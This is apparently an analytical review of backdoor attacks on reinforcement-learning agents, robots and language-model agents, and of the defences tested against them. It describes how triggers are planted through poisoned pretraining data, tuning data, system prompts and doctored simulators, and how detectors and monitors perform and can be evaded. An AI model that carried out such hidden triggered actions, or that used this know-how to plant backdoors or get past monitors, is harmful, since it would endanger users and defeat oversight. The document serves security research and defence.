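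The direct evidence on cars comes from simulation. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tests five driving agents trained on fixed datasets, using the movements of nearby vehicles as the trigger. It describes studying such attacks in simulation as a stepping stone to real-world deployment, and notes that altered-pixel triggers are unreliable in complex traffic. The Daze study's model intersection gives some reason to think that a backdoor in a driving policy could still work outside the simulator, but it doesn't establish a success rate on real roads.

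There is even less evidence for drones. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) found that triggers made a model misclassify landing zones, but it tested this on datasets, not in flight. In flight, the camera would record the trigger from changing heights and angles while being moved by wind and vibration. A drone also can't safely cut its motors in mid-air, so an emergency brake like a wheeled robot's would offer less protection.

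Industrial arms are the best-supported case of the three, because researchers have tested commercial models. They also suit a backdoor because they stay in one place and repeat the same task, so their view of the workspace changes little. An arm's controller can reject movements that exceed its limits on speed, force or position, which prevents some of the most violent behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these limits don't stop an arm from making smooth movements that do the task wrongly, such as putting a battery in backwards. The damage in their trials was limited to dropped screws and solder wire.

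## Experiments on language-model agents and robots directed by language models

A language model becomes an agent when software executes some of the text the model writes. A coding agent writes commands that run on a computer, a shopping agent chooses what to click on a web page, and a robot planner writes a list of steps for the robot. The definition of an action-level backdoor still applies if the observation is the text or images the model receives and the action is the command or step it writes.

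The number of possible actions is far larger, though. A language model writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and with 50 plausible choices for each token, there would be about 10³⁴ possible 20-token commands. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each token of a 20-token command a probability of 0.99, it writes the command correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

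An Atari agent has only a few actions to choose from, but a language model can produce so many commands that it will almost never try a particular one by chance. Trial-and-error training therefore has no opportunity to reward that command. This may be why most attacks on language-model agents teach the target action through text or worked examples. Their results show how well such agents respond to triggers, but not whether reinforcement learning could have planted the backdoor.

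### Poisoned pretraining data

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who can only add documents to a model's pretraining web text. They trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the total. The backdoor's target action was a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's computer.

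The researchers then trained each model as a command-line agent in three further stages, all on clean data. The model copied good examples, learned from people's preferences between answers, and finally practised command-line tasks by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its results. The backdoor therefore didn't come from reinforcement learning, though this training could have removed it.

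Attack success barely changed between training stages. For the largest model and the more effective of two triggers, it was 92.0% after the first of these stages, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This is likely in part because reinforcement learning corrects only what the agent does in training. If the trigger never appears there, the agent never loses reward for carrying out the attacker's command.

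The more effective of the two triggers was ordinary text that the intended victims would naturally use in their requests. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success, ordinary text | Attack success, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

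Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once, so these percentages are not success rates for a single attempt. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who will settle for any of a large number of machines, but the measure is much less informative about a single encounter. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is consistent with a per-attempt success rate anywhere from about 3% to 93%. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, that chance would be about 8%.

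When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in a different style, the attack's success with the ordinary-text trigger also fell, from 92.7% to 3.2%. The 10.5% figure for the rare string averages three training runs, one of which reached 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%.

The evidence that the poison caused the behaviour is strong. Models trained on clean data never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on ordinary tests. The largest poisoned and clean models reproduced the reference command exactly on 11.5% and 11.9% of test tasks, respectively. Exact matching is strict because many tasks have several correct answers, but these agents are still much weaker than agents people use for real work.

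Success rose with model size under every version of the attack, and Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable. Three small models are weak evidence for that forecast. Commercial developers also often add a training stage focused on high-quality text, and its effect on the backdoor is unknown.

The 0.1% poisoning rate amounts to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the backdoored behavior still appeared on 1.4% of requests containing the rare string and on none without it, though this result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues put the documents directly into the training set. They cite earlier work showing that outsiders can get text into web-scale datasets, but they did not test that step themselves.

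An attacker who uses the ordinary-text trigger doesn't need to do anything after the agent is deployed, because the victim supplies the trigger, but the attacker can't choose when this happens. Timing matters less here than it would for a robot at a road crossing, because a command that runs the attacker's program can do damage at almost any time. The attacker can also replace the program later without changing the model, so the same target action can have many different effects.

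### Tampering after pretraining

An attacker with access to later stages of development has more options. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Their work concerns post-training, the stages that turn a general model into a useful assistant or agent. Post-training can include reinforcement learning, but the danger they describe exists whichever learning algorithm is used, because it comes from datasets and checkpoints that developers obtain from others.

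Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) covers a separate attack, called Lazarus, in which the attacker edits fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. The attack involves no training, and so no reinforcement learning. It requires access to the stored weights, a much stronger assumption than being able to publish web pages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique used in a real attack.

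*Malice in Agentland*, presented at a conference in May 2026, studies backdoors in agents fine-tuned on records of web browsing and tool use. An attacker might poison those records directly, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the collection environment so that developers save the attacker's actions as good examples. The last method resembles the doctored simulator in the Daze study, except that the agent learns by copying the records rather than from rewards.

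Most backdoors of this kind cause one action. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) aimed to control an agent over several steps. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, without any reinforcement learning. Their agent shopped on a simulated website, and the attacker wanted it to choose the most expensive item. The user's request contained the first trigger, and each wrong action led to a page containing the next trigger.

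This is a chain of action-level backdoors, with one trigger and one action per step. The website presents the later triggers itself, so the attacker doesn't need to stay in contact with the agent, unlike one who redirects a car junction by junction. But the attacker has to explore the site beforehand to find out what the agent will see, and the chain might break if a real shop changed its pages.

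The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time across four text models and one that also handled images, and incomplete chains hardly ever triggered it. The test set for the text models contained 393 task records. The backdoored agents did as well as or better than the originals on normal tasks and handled distractions better. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the added training examples, some of which taught the agent to turn back when it reached an unexpected page. The backdoor itself probably doesn't help, since clean examples of turning back might bring the same benefit. A buyer comparing the two agents on normal tasks could still prefer the backdoored one.

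### Trigger words in robot planners

A household robot may ask a language model on a central server to turn "make coffee" into a list of steps. The robot's owner often can't retrain that model, so they tune a small set of extra parameters for the robot's tasks instead. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in those parameters by poisoning a tenth of the tuning data. They left the model on the server unchanged, and the tuning did not use reinforcement learning. The paper was accepted for a major robotics conference in 2026.

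The experiments covered seven language models, with two trigger words each. When the request contained a trigger word, the models' plans included the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, the models gave safe plans at least 99.4% of the time.

Those figures measure the plans as written. When the researchers ran ordinary plans in a household simulator, clean planners achieved the goal only 37% to 69% of the time on average, depending on the model. Harmful plans can also fail during execution, although writing a memorised one is easier than working out a good plan for a new request. In the physical demonstration, a robot arm followed a triggered plan and cut a toy hand with a toy knife. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would succeed.

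After the attack, all five models tested in the simulator had slightly higher average performance on normal tasks, but success on individual tasks changed greatly in both directions. For one model, success at using a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who checked each task would notice the differences but could easily attribute them to chance variation between training runs.

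Adding more triggers can make a backdoor less precise. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave a planner ten triggers chosen by earlier papers' methods, unrelated words also produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing triggers cut this to 2.5%. Users would soon notice a backdoor with the higher rate during normal use.

In these experiments, the person who activates the backdoor can already give the robot instructions, so they could openly ask for something harmful. But one odd word in a normal request attracts less attention than an openly harmful request, and the planner has learned to respond to that word reliably.

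In *PROTEA*, the same group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence in which a second language model judges each step of a plan before the robot carries it out. The system keeps a running record of the relevant objects because a step can be harmless alone but dangerous in context. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, and a judge that checked only the last step would miss the danger.

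One study used 91 dangerous behaviours to create harmful versions of 750 ordinary household plans. In the harder cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The study compared its step-by-step method for detecting harmful plans with a simpler one that reads the whole plan at once. With the simpler method, at least 90% of the plans flagged by each of six language models were harmful, but some of the models missed a large share of the harmful plans.

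The test plans didn't come from backdoored planners. The plan in the toy-hand demonstration looks more like the easy cases, since its harmful steps are explicit and come together at the end. A more careful attacker could aim for plans like the harder cases. The defence assumes that the judge is trustworthy, and it involves no reinforcement learning.

### A robot's own actions as the trigger

A small control policy without memory responds only to its current observation. Language-model agents usually keep a record of the conversation or of their recent actions, which gives an attacker another place for a trigger. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, September 2026) studied a robot controller that stops when its recent actions include a particular sequence, so the backdoor can activate without any change in the robot's surroundings.

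The rule behind this backdoor was an extra line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a language model and that users often can't see. Nobody trained it into the model, through reinforcement learning or any other method, so it doesn't strictly meet the definition of a backdoor planted during training. It is also the kind of explicit switch that Wang and colleagues avoided, so it stays secret only if the provider keeps the instructions hidden.

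The researchers tested three language models on three simulated four-legged robots in three rooms, with ten trials for each combination. The robot had four minutes to find its way out. It escaped in 240 of 270 trials without the trigger sequence and in 1 of 270 with it. In that one trial, it left the room before the researchers had activated the backdoor.

That is a very large effect, but the test made the backdoor easy to activate. The researchers inserted the sequence into the robot's memory by hand after 20 steps. The trials therefore don't show whether the sequence would occur naturally often enough to matter but rarely enough to escape the owner's notice. The measure of success also counts every failure to escape, including any the trigger didn't cause, and the robot failed in about one trial in nine without the trigger.

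The target action was an emergency stop, which is often the safest thing a robot can do but could be dangerous in traffic or during a rescue. Obidov and colleagues mention collisions as another possible target, but in the reported trials they measured only stopping, and only in simulation.

Memory also weakens the distinction between action-level and policy-level backdoors. The hidden rule applied whenever the sequence was in the robot's record of recent actions, so a single occurrence of the sequence could keep the robot still for several steps. Obidov and colleagues suggest clearing the record from time to time, but this would make the robot worse at long tasks that require it to remember what it has done.

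### Models that turn images and instructions into movement

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" and output movements without first writing a plan. This makes them the most similar to the control policies tested on physical robots. Most of them learn by copying human demonstrations.

*BadVLA* (2025) fine-tuned the openly available model OpenVLA without reinforcement learning. In simulated tasks with a patch in the image as the trigger, the robot's success rate without the trigger and the attack success rate were both above 95%. With a stick as the trigger, the attack success rate reached 98.3%, while success without the trigger fell to 93.3% on one set of tasks. Simpler poisoning methods either ruined the robot's normal performance or left the robot insensitive to the trigger.

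These tests calculate the attack success rate by comparing task success with and without the trigger. The rate measures whether the robot fails at its task, not whether it takes an action the attacker chose. The difference between the two can be large, as it was for the robot arm in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*.

*AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks on these models, identified the same weakness in earlier work. It introduced a backdoor that makes the robot perform a long, predetermined sequence of movements, planted through altered demonstrations, again without reinforcement learning. A fixed sequence is more than a single target action but less flexible than a second policy, because it may no longer achieve what the attacker wanted if someone moves an object.

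In November 2026, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* described attacks on a smaller model that also learned by copying demonstrations. One of the attacks requires both a particular starting position of the robot and a change to the camera image. The robot is meant to behave normally if only one condition is present, so an inspector who tested each separately would miss the backdoor. However, the attacker has to bring about both conditions.

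### Backdoors planted through checkable rewards

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and tool use. A program, rather than a person, checks each answer and assigns the reward. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor during this process by poisoning only the training prompts. Training then rewards harmful answers and penalizes refusals, much as in the early Atari attacks. Performance on the real training tasks hardly changed.

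This is direct evidence that a language model can learn a backdoor through reinforcement learning, but the backdoor produces harmful text, not an action. The trigger makes the model answer questions it would normally refuse. Countless different responses would count as success, and the model may sometimes produce one by accident. A single exact command is much more specific, so this result doesn't show that the same training would teach a model to produce one.

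### Permissions and the size of the damage

A robot's motors, weight and surroundings limit the harm it can do. A software agent is limited by its permissions, meaning the files, accounts and systems it may use. In the Lazarus demonstration, the attacker's code ran with whatever permissions the agent already had. If an agent has no internet access, a command that fetches an outside program will fail. An agent with a company's administrator passwords could give the attacker control of the company's whole network.

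Attack success is an even weaker measure of harm for language-model agents than for robots. The experiments on poisoned pretraining counted how often the agent wrote the attacker's command. A language model that reviewed the commands judged that 98.5% of those produced by the ordinary-text trigger would have downloaded and run the program, but any damage would depend on the computer. A robot can often recover from one wrong step, but a command can delete files or copy passwords in a second, and the agent's later good behaviour won't undo that.

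Limits on what a software agent can do are easier to change than a robot's weight. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, running their commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures can be used without knowing the trigger. They are hardest to apply to coding agents, whose normal work often involves installing software and running unfamiliar programs.

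## Tests of methods for finding and blocking backdoors

Most published defences for reinforcement learning agents do more than limit permissions and try to find the backdoor or stop it from taking effect. A defender can try this before training, after training or while the agent is running.

### Before training

Someone who trains an agent on another organisation's simulator can first check the simulator's code for anything that alters observations or the effects of actions. They can also isolate the training computer so that no outside program can tamper with the agent's experience, which would remove the access that the *SleeperNets* threat model assumes. The main studies of defences all start with an agent that has already been trained, so they don't measure how often inspectors notice doctored code or how well isolation works.

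A simpler precaution is to reject any reward outside the range the task can produce. This check would have missed the first Atari backdoors, because Kiourti and colleagues kept the altered rewards within the normal range of −1 to 1.

The *Adversarial Inception* experiments indirectly test the same precaution, since Rathbun and colleagues required every attack to keep rewards realistic. Under this restriction, the older attacks largely failed on several tasks, but Q-Incept still worked. A range check also can't detect a doctored simulator that leaves the rewards unchanged, like the one in the Daze study. The check is worth having because it takes little effort, but passing it is weak evidence that an agent has no backdoor.

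### Early tests on Atari agents

By 2019, researchers had developed several defences for image classifiers, and Kiourti and colleagues tried two of them on their Breakout agents.

Activation clustering is a method for finding poisoned examples in the training data. The defender runs the data through the trained network, records the activity of its last layer, and uses that activity to sort the inputs that led to the same output into two groups. In a backdoored road-sign classifier, ordinary speed-limit signs and marked stop signs both get the label "speed limit", but the label depends on different features in each case, so they should end up in separate groups.

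Sorting the states into two groups did not isolate the triggered ones for the Breakout agent. Kiourti and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few triggered states to form a separate group, and that the two groups instead reflected two different reasons the agent seemed to have for choosing the target action in normal play. Even when triggered states made up 10% of the sample, they fell inside one of the normal groups. They separated only when the researchers asked for three groups, and a defender who didn't already know which states were poisoned would have had no reason to choose three.

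Neural Cleanse needs no training data. For each possible output, it searches for a small change to the input that makes the network choose that output. If one output needs a much smaller change than the others, the network may have a backdoor leading to it. On the agent with a target action, the search recovered a patch close to the real trigger, and Kiourti and colleagues thought a defender would recognise the attack from it. On the agent they had trained to act at random, the search produced a different pattern for each of the game's four actions and missed the real trigger.

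The failure matters less for action-level backdoors, which by definition have a target action. But a search that checks each output in turn works only when there are few outputs, and Kiourti and colleagues noted that no defence available at the time extended to continuous actions.

Finding a trigger is also easier than removing the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues later used Neural Cleanse to repair a backdoored Breakout agent, its score fell from 16.3 to 6.5 with the trigger and from 22.9 to 8.2 without it. The repair lowered the agent's normal score more than the trigger had.

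### Searching for triggers in a simulator

A trigger can also be an opponent's behaviour, as in *BACKDOORL*, in which case there is no patch to recover. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searched for such triggers by training a second agent to play against the suspect agent and rewarding it when the suspect did badly. The second agent acted for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stood still for 50 steps while the software added up the suspect's rewards or checked whether the suspect had fallen over. The wait was needed because a triggered agent's performance declined over several steps, and its first few rewards were much like those of a clean agent.

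Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game. A single search often failed. In the hardest cases, it found a trigger from only 11.6% of random starting conditions for the four-legged ants and 36.6% for the humanoids. If each search has an 11.6% chance of success and the searches are independent, at least one of 25 will find a trigger about 95% of the time (1 − 0.884²⁵). By combining many starting conditions, they identified every backdoored agent and flagged no clean ones. With 50 clean agents per game, this result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

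A search typically took two to three hours, and retraining the agent to ignore the discovered triggers took about two more. Retraining raised the agents' winning rates by at least 3% more than the simpler repair method from *BACKDOORL* did.

Chen and colleagues replaced the second agent with a planning program called Plan2Cleanse. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to try out sequences of moves in a simulator and spend more time on those that seem likely to make the suspect do badly. The researchers tested it on two versions of Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile network, where the suspect assigned phones to base stations and one phone's signals could activate the backdoor. The table shows how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

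| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Network, backdoor activates easily | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, activates moderately often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, rarely activates | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no valid triggers in clean agents. With the ants, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so PolicyCleanse's result there is weak evidence that its training helps. The results on the humanoid and network tasks are better evidence that a guided search helps. Plan2Cleanse still missed about a quarter of the least responsive backdoors, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no search of this kind is guaranteed to find a rare trigger.

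Both methods look for poor performance, so they suit backdoors that make an agent lose a whole game. A single wrong action may do too little damage to be noticed unless the defender is looking for a specific accident. Chen and colleagues let the defender define such events, and for the humanoids they used a fall as the sign of failure.

Plan2Cleanse can also protect a running agent. When an opponent's move resembles a trigger found in the earlier search, it simulates alternative actions and replaces the agent's action with the best one it finds. With this defence, the triggered humanoid won 53.3% of its games, up from 34.7% with no defence and 39.7% after PolicyCleanse. But a clean agent won only 47.0%, so part of the gain probably came from planning ahead, which can improve any agent's play. PolicyCleanse worked better for the ants, which won 40.3% of their games after it and 31.3% with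 Plan2Cleanse.

For Atari games, the program instead blanks out each of 49 squares of the screen in turn and looks for one that consistently changes the agent's action. In tests with four trigger shapes, 70% to 94% of the useful frames pointed to the right square. However, the trigger was already present in a tenth of the frames examined, so this method can locate a trigger only after the attacker has started using it.

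BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) reconstruct a trigger and then retrain the agent to remove its effect. Both can handle triggers that are patches or an opponent's behaviour. SHINE was among the best methods in tests by Yu and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, even with the official code and help from SHINE's first author.

### Cleaning observations and watching activations

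While the agent is running, a defender can try to remove the trigger from each observation before it reaches the policy. In a method that Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, the defender collects normal observations and works out how they vary. Software then rebuilds each new observation using only that normal variation. Suppose two sensor readings are always equal in normal use, and a trigger changes them from 4 and 4 to 3 and 5. The nearest pair of equal readings is 4 and 4, so the software restores the original observation.

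*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that manage radio networks. Its threat model assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the normal variation, so its results cover only such attacks. The method used 2,048 clean observations by default but still restored full performance with eight. Eight observations can represent at most eight independent kinds of variation, so the normal data in this task is presumably much simpler than camera images.

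Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that the method of Bharti and colleagues failed against one kind of trigger in Breakout. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. Yu and colleagues needed only 2.2 hours to prepare and run it in their Atari tests, but the agent took more than five times as long to make decisions with the defence. This delay could rule the method out for a robot that has to react quickly.

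Vyas and colleagues instead monitored activity inside the network. They used the grid world from Ashcraft and Karra's experiment and recorded 64 neurons during 10,000 episodes without the trigger. For each neuron, they set a normal range that excluded the highest 2% and lowest 2% of values. Their detector raised an alarm when too many neurons were outside their ranges. One neuron can't be enough to raise it, because each is outside its range 4% of the time in normal use, so about 2.6 of the 64 are outside on average.

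The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it. Vyas and colleagues chose that version after comparing nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm levels on episodes that included the trigger. A real defender could measure false alarms on clean episodes but might do worse without triggered episodes to help choose the best detector.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, then over 1,000 episodes the detector would raise about 30 false alarms and, on average, 0.92 correct ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a person, but a person who receives about 30 false alarms for every correct one may stop taking them seriously.

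### Uncertainty about each step

Many detectors need access to the network's internals or a complete episode. *PolicyGuard* describes a detector that needs only the observations and actions so far. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions and estimates how uncertain each one is. The uncertainty is low for situations similar to its training data and high for unfamiliar ones.

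The researchers fitted the model to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The model has to assess each new step before the episode ends, so the program joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. A high average suggests that the agent is behaving unusually.

The tests covered three Atari games with triggers in the observation and four two-player contests with triggers in an opponent's behaviour. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

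| Detector | Average AUROC, trigger in the observation | Average AUROC, trigger in an opponent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – |

STRIP is an older defence for classifiers that blends other images into the input and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. It did best in the Atari games, but it needs the probability of every action, while PolicyGuard needs only the action taken. STRIP, Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse fell to about 0.5 against a second set of backdoors, which the researchers programmed by hand instead of training into the agent. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878 against these backdoors.

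PolicyGuard also performed fairly well against attackers who knew about the defence. In Breakout, its AUROC was still 0.837. In two of the contests, its developers couldn't plant a backdoor that both avoided detection and left the agent's normal play intact. These results cover only the evasion methods that the developers tried.

*PolicyGuard* also proves that backdoored steps have higher average uncertainty than normal ones, but the proof assumes that the network's internal representation of a backdoored step is farther from the normal examples. That assumption already contains most of what a defender would want to know, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. All the experiments used simulators, and detection became much worse when the researchers added enough random noise to the observations. Real sensors are also noisy, and *PolicyGuard* acknowledges that nobody has validated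 the method on them.

AUROC doesn't directly show how many alarms a user would get. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of backdoored steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, while wrongly flagging about 10% of normal steps in each game. At that rate, a robot making ten decisions a second would trigger about 3,600 false alarms an hour.

The researchers tested only the first four steps after each backdoor activated, because their agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari games and ten in the two-player contests. If the detector catches each step independently 75% of the time, it will catch at least one of the four 99.6% of the time. If a backdoor does its damage in one step, the detector will catch it only 75% of the time.

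### Shifts in action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, watches the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. The defender first records their averages and standard deviations during normal operation. At each later step, the software calculates a drift score:

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its normal average and standard deviation. Suppose a delivery robot's probability of braking hard normally averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probability jumps to 0.95, that action alone adds ½ × (0.90/0.05)² = 162 to the score.

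The formula compares the action with the robot's usual behaviour and doesn't use the current observation. A rare but correct action, such as braking for a child, can therefore score as high as an attack.

When the score is high five times in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing, on average, half of the agent's actions. In single-agent tasks, the replacement is the most common action at the same time step in earlier clean runs. Yu and colleagues found that this worked well in Atari games. Replacing actions this way would be dangerous for a robot at a road crossing, because the usual action 400 steps into a trip doesn't depend on whether a car is coming now.

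BehaviorGuard was compared with seven other defences over 1,000 rounds for each task. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the trigger, then with it.

| Defence | Breakout score | Space Invaders score | You Shall Not Pass, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 48.7% / 18.3% |
| Ordinary retraining | 435 / 309 | 762 / 752 | 37.3% / 27.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 / 23 | 318 / 397 | – |
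| STRIP | 477 / 445 | 707 / 796 | – |
| Bharti and colleagues | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | – |
| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 | 44.1% / 43.6% |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | 48.4% / 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 51.0% / 47.8% |

SHINE and BehaviorGuard both restored normal performance. SHINE raised the Breakout agent's score well above its original level, which suggests that its retraining also made the agent better at the game. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for preparation and 1,000 test episodes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

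BehaviorGuard had a clearer advantage when the attack kept rewards within a realistic range. It scored 1.09, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD, on a scale where 0 is the triggered agent's performance without a defence and 1 is full recovery. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the other methods rely on unusual rewards as a clue.

The poor results for Bharti and colleagues' method conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that it gave the best protection in both Pong and Breakout. Chen and colleagues used shorter games and different backdoored agents, so a defence's rank in one comparison is a poor guide to how it will do in another. In each study, the researchers also chose the test conditions for their own method and had to adapt the competing methods.

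Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep the drift score low. They also warn that a new opponent or an updated policy may require new baseline measurements. A delivery robot would meet new conditions whenever the weather or its route changed.

### False alarms and single actions

Yu and colleagues set BehaviorGuard's alarm threshold at a drift score that 5% of normal steps exceed. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, this means

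10 × 3,600 × 0.05 = 1,800

false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. BehaviorGuard deals with this by waiting for five alarms in a row. If alarms were independent, five in a row would occur on only 0.05⁵ of steps, or about once every 89 hours.

In practice, alarms tend to come in runs because consecutive observations are usually very similar. If a false alarm on one step makes a false alarm on the next 80% likely, the condition is met on 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, of steps. That is roughly 740 steps an hour, and BehaviorGuard would replace the robot's action on about half of them. The true figure depends on the robot and its surroundings, so a developer would have to measure it in use.

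Waiting for the fifth alarm also gives the backdoor more time to affect the agent's actions. At ten decisions a second, the fifth alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first. In that time, a delivery robot moving at half a metre per second travels 20 cm, which may not matter, but a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Even after the fifth alarm, the first attempt to replace the action succeeds only half the time.

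A detector that waits for a fifth alarm won't respond to a backdoor that is active for only one step. This matters most when a single action can do the damage, as in Frogger or when a software agent deletes files. A detector that reacts to the first alarm could prevent such actions, but it would also interrupt the robot in the example 1,800 times an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions but let more backdoored actions through.

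### What the defender must already have

Chen and colleagues compared defences by what they require, and most of the table below follows their classification. The entries for PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard come from the descriptions of those methods.

| Defence | Access to the network's weights | Clean data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
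| SHINE | Yes | No | Yes |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bharti and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Vyas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| PolicyGuard | No | Yes | No |
| BehaviorGuard | No, but needs action probabilities | Yes | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | No |

Methods marked "No" under clean data can still have other requirements. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both run the suspect agent many times in a simulator, and Plan2Cleanse also needs the simulator during use to try out alternative actions. Choosing one replacement action took about 2,000 simulated steps for the humanoids and an average of 26 milliseconds in the mobile network, where the planning was much simpler.

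Victims of a doctored simulator most need a trustworthy environment, but they may have no other simulator, and episodes recorded in the doctored one are not clean. PolicyGuard uses 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to 4 million steps in total. If the trigger appeared on 1% of them, as it did during training in the Daze intersection task, the supposedly clean data would include up to 40,000 triggered steps, and the model could learn to treat the backdoor as normal behaviour. Real-world recordings would avoid this problem, but collecting thousands of episodes on a physical robot would be slow and expensive.

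### Independent limits on actions

A defender who can't find the trigger can still restrict what the agent does. For example, a separate program could cap a robot's speed or stop it from moving forward when a distance sensor detects something close ahead. The program checks whether an action is dangerous, regardless of whether a backdoor, a sensor fault or ordinary bad training caused it. In *PROTEA*, a language model checks household robots' plans on a similar principle.

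A safety limit has to be separate from the policy. Developers sometimes train an agent to keep some measure of danger below a set level, but *PNAct* shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such an agent too. The agent then breaks the limit only in episodes with the trigger, so a good safety record in ordinary tests is no evidence that it will stay safe when someone activates the backdoor.

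Limits that operate separately from the policy have had little direct testing against backdoors. The closest case is Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which a robot running its own braking software still crashed in at least one triggered trial. A proper test would run the same backdoored policy with the limit on and off, and count both the accidents the limit prevented and the normal actions it blocked. None of the defence studies above includes this comparison.

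A limit on when the robot may cross a road can be harder to design than it sounds. If the robot needs six seconds to cross, a car at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres in that time, so a rule that blocks the robot whenever a car is too close requires a sensor that can detect cars at least that far away. With a sensor that reaches only 30 metres, the rule would let the robot drive out in front of a car it couldn't yet detect. A safer rule would let the robot cross only at traffic lights, but this would make some deliveries longer or impossible.

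Limits also work better against some target actions than others. A speed cap reduces the damage from a backdoor that makes a robot accelerate, but it does nothing about one that makes a network-defence agent stay idle during an attack. That agent's developer would need a separate system to respond to the attack when the agent didn't.

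## Which deployments are most exposed, and what the public record shows

The right limits on an agent's actions depend on where the agent works, and so does the danger from a backdoor. Four questions largely decide how exposed a deployment is to an action-level backdoor:

- Did outsiders supply the training environment, the data or the weights?
- Can an outsider put something in front of the agent's sensors, or into whatever else it observes?
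- How much harm can one wrong action do before anyone can correct it?
- Does anything independent of the policy check the action?

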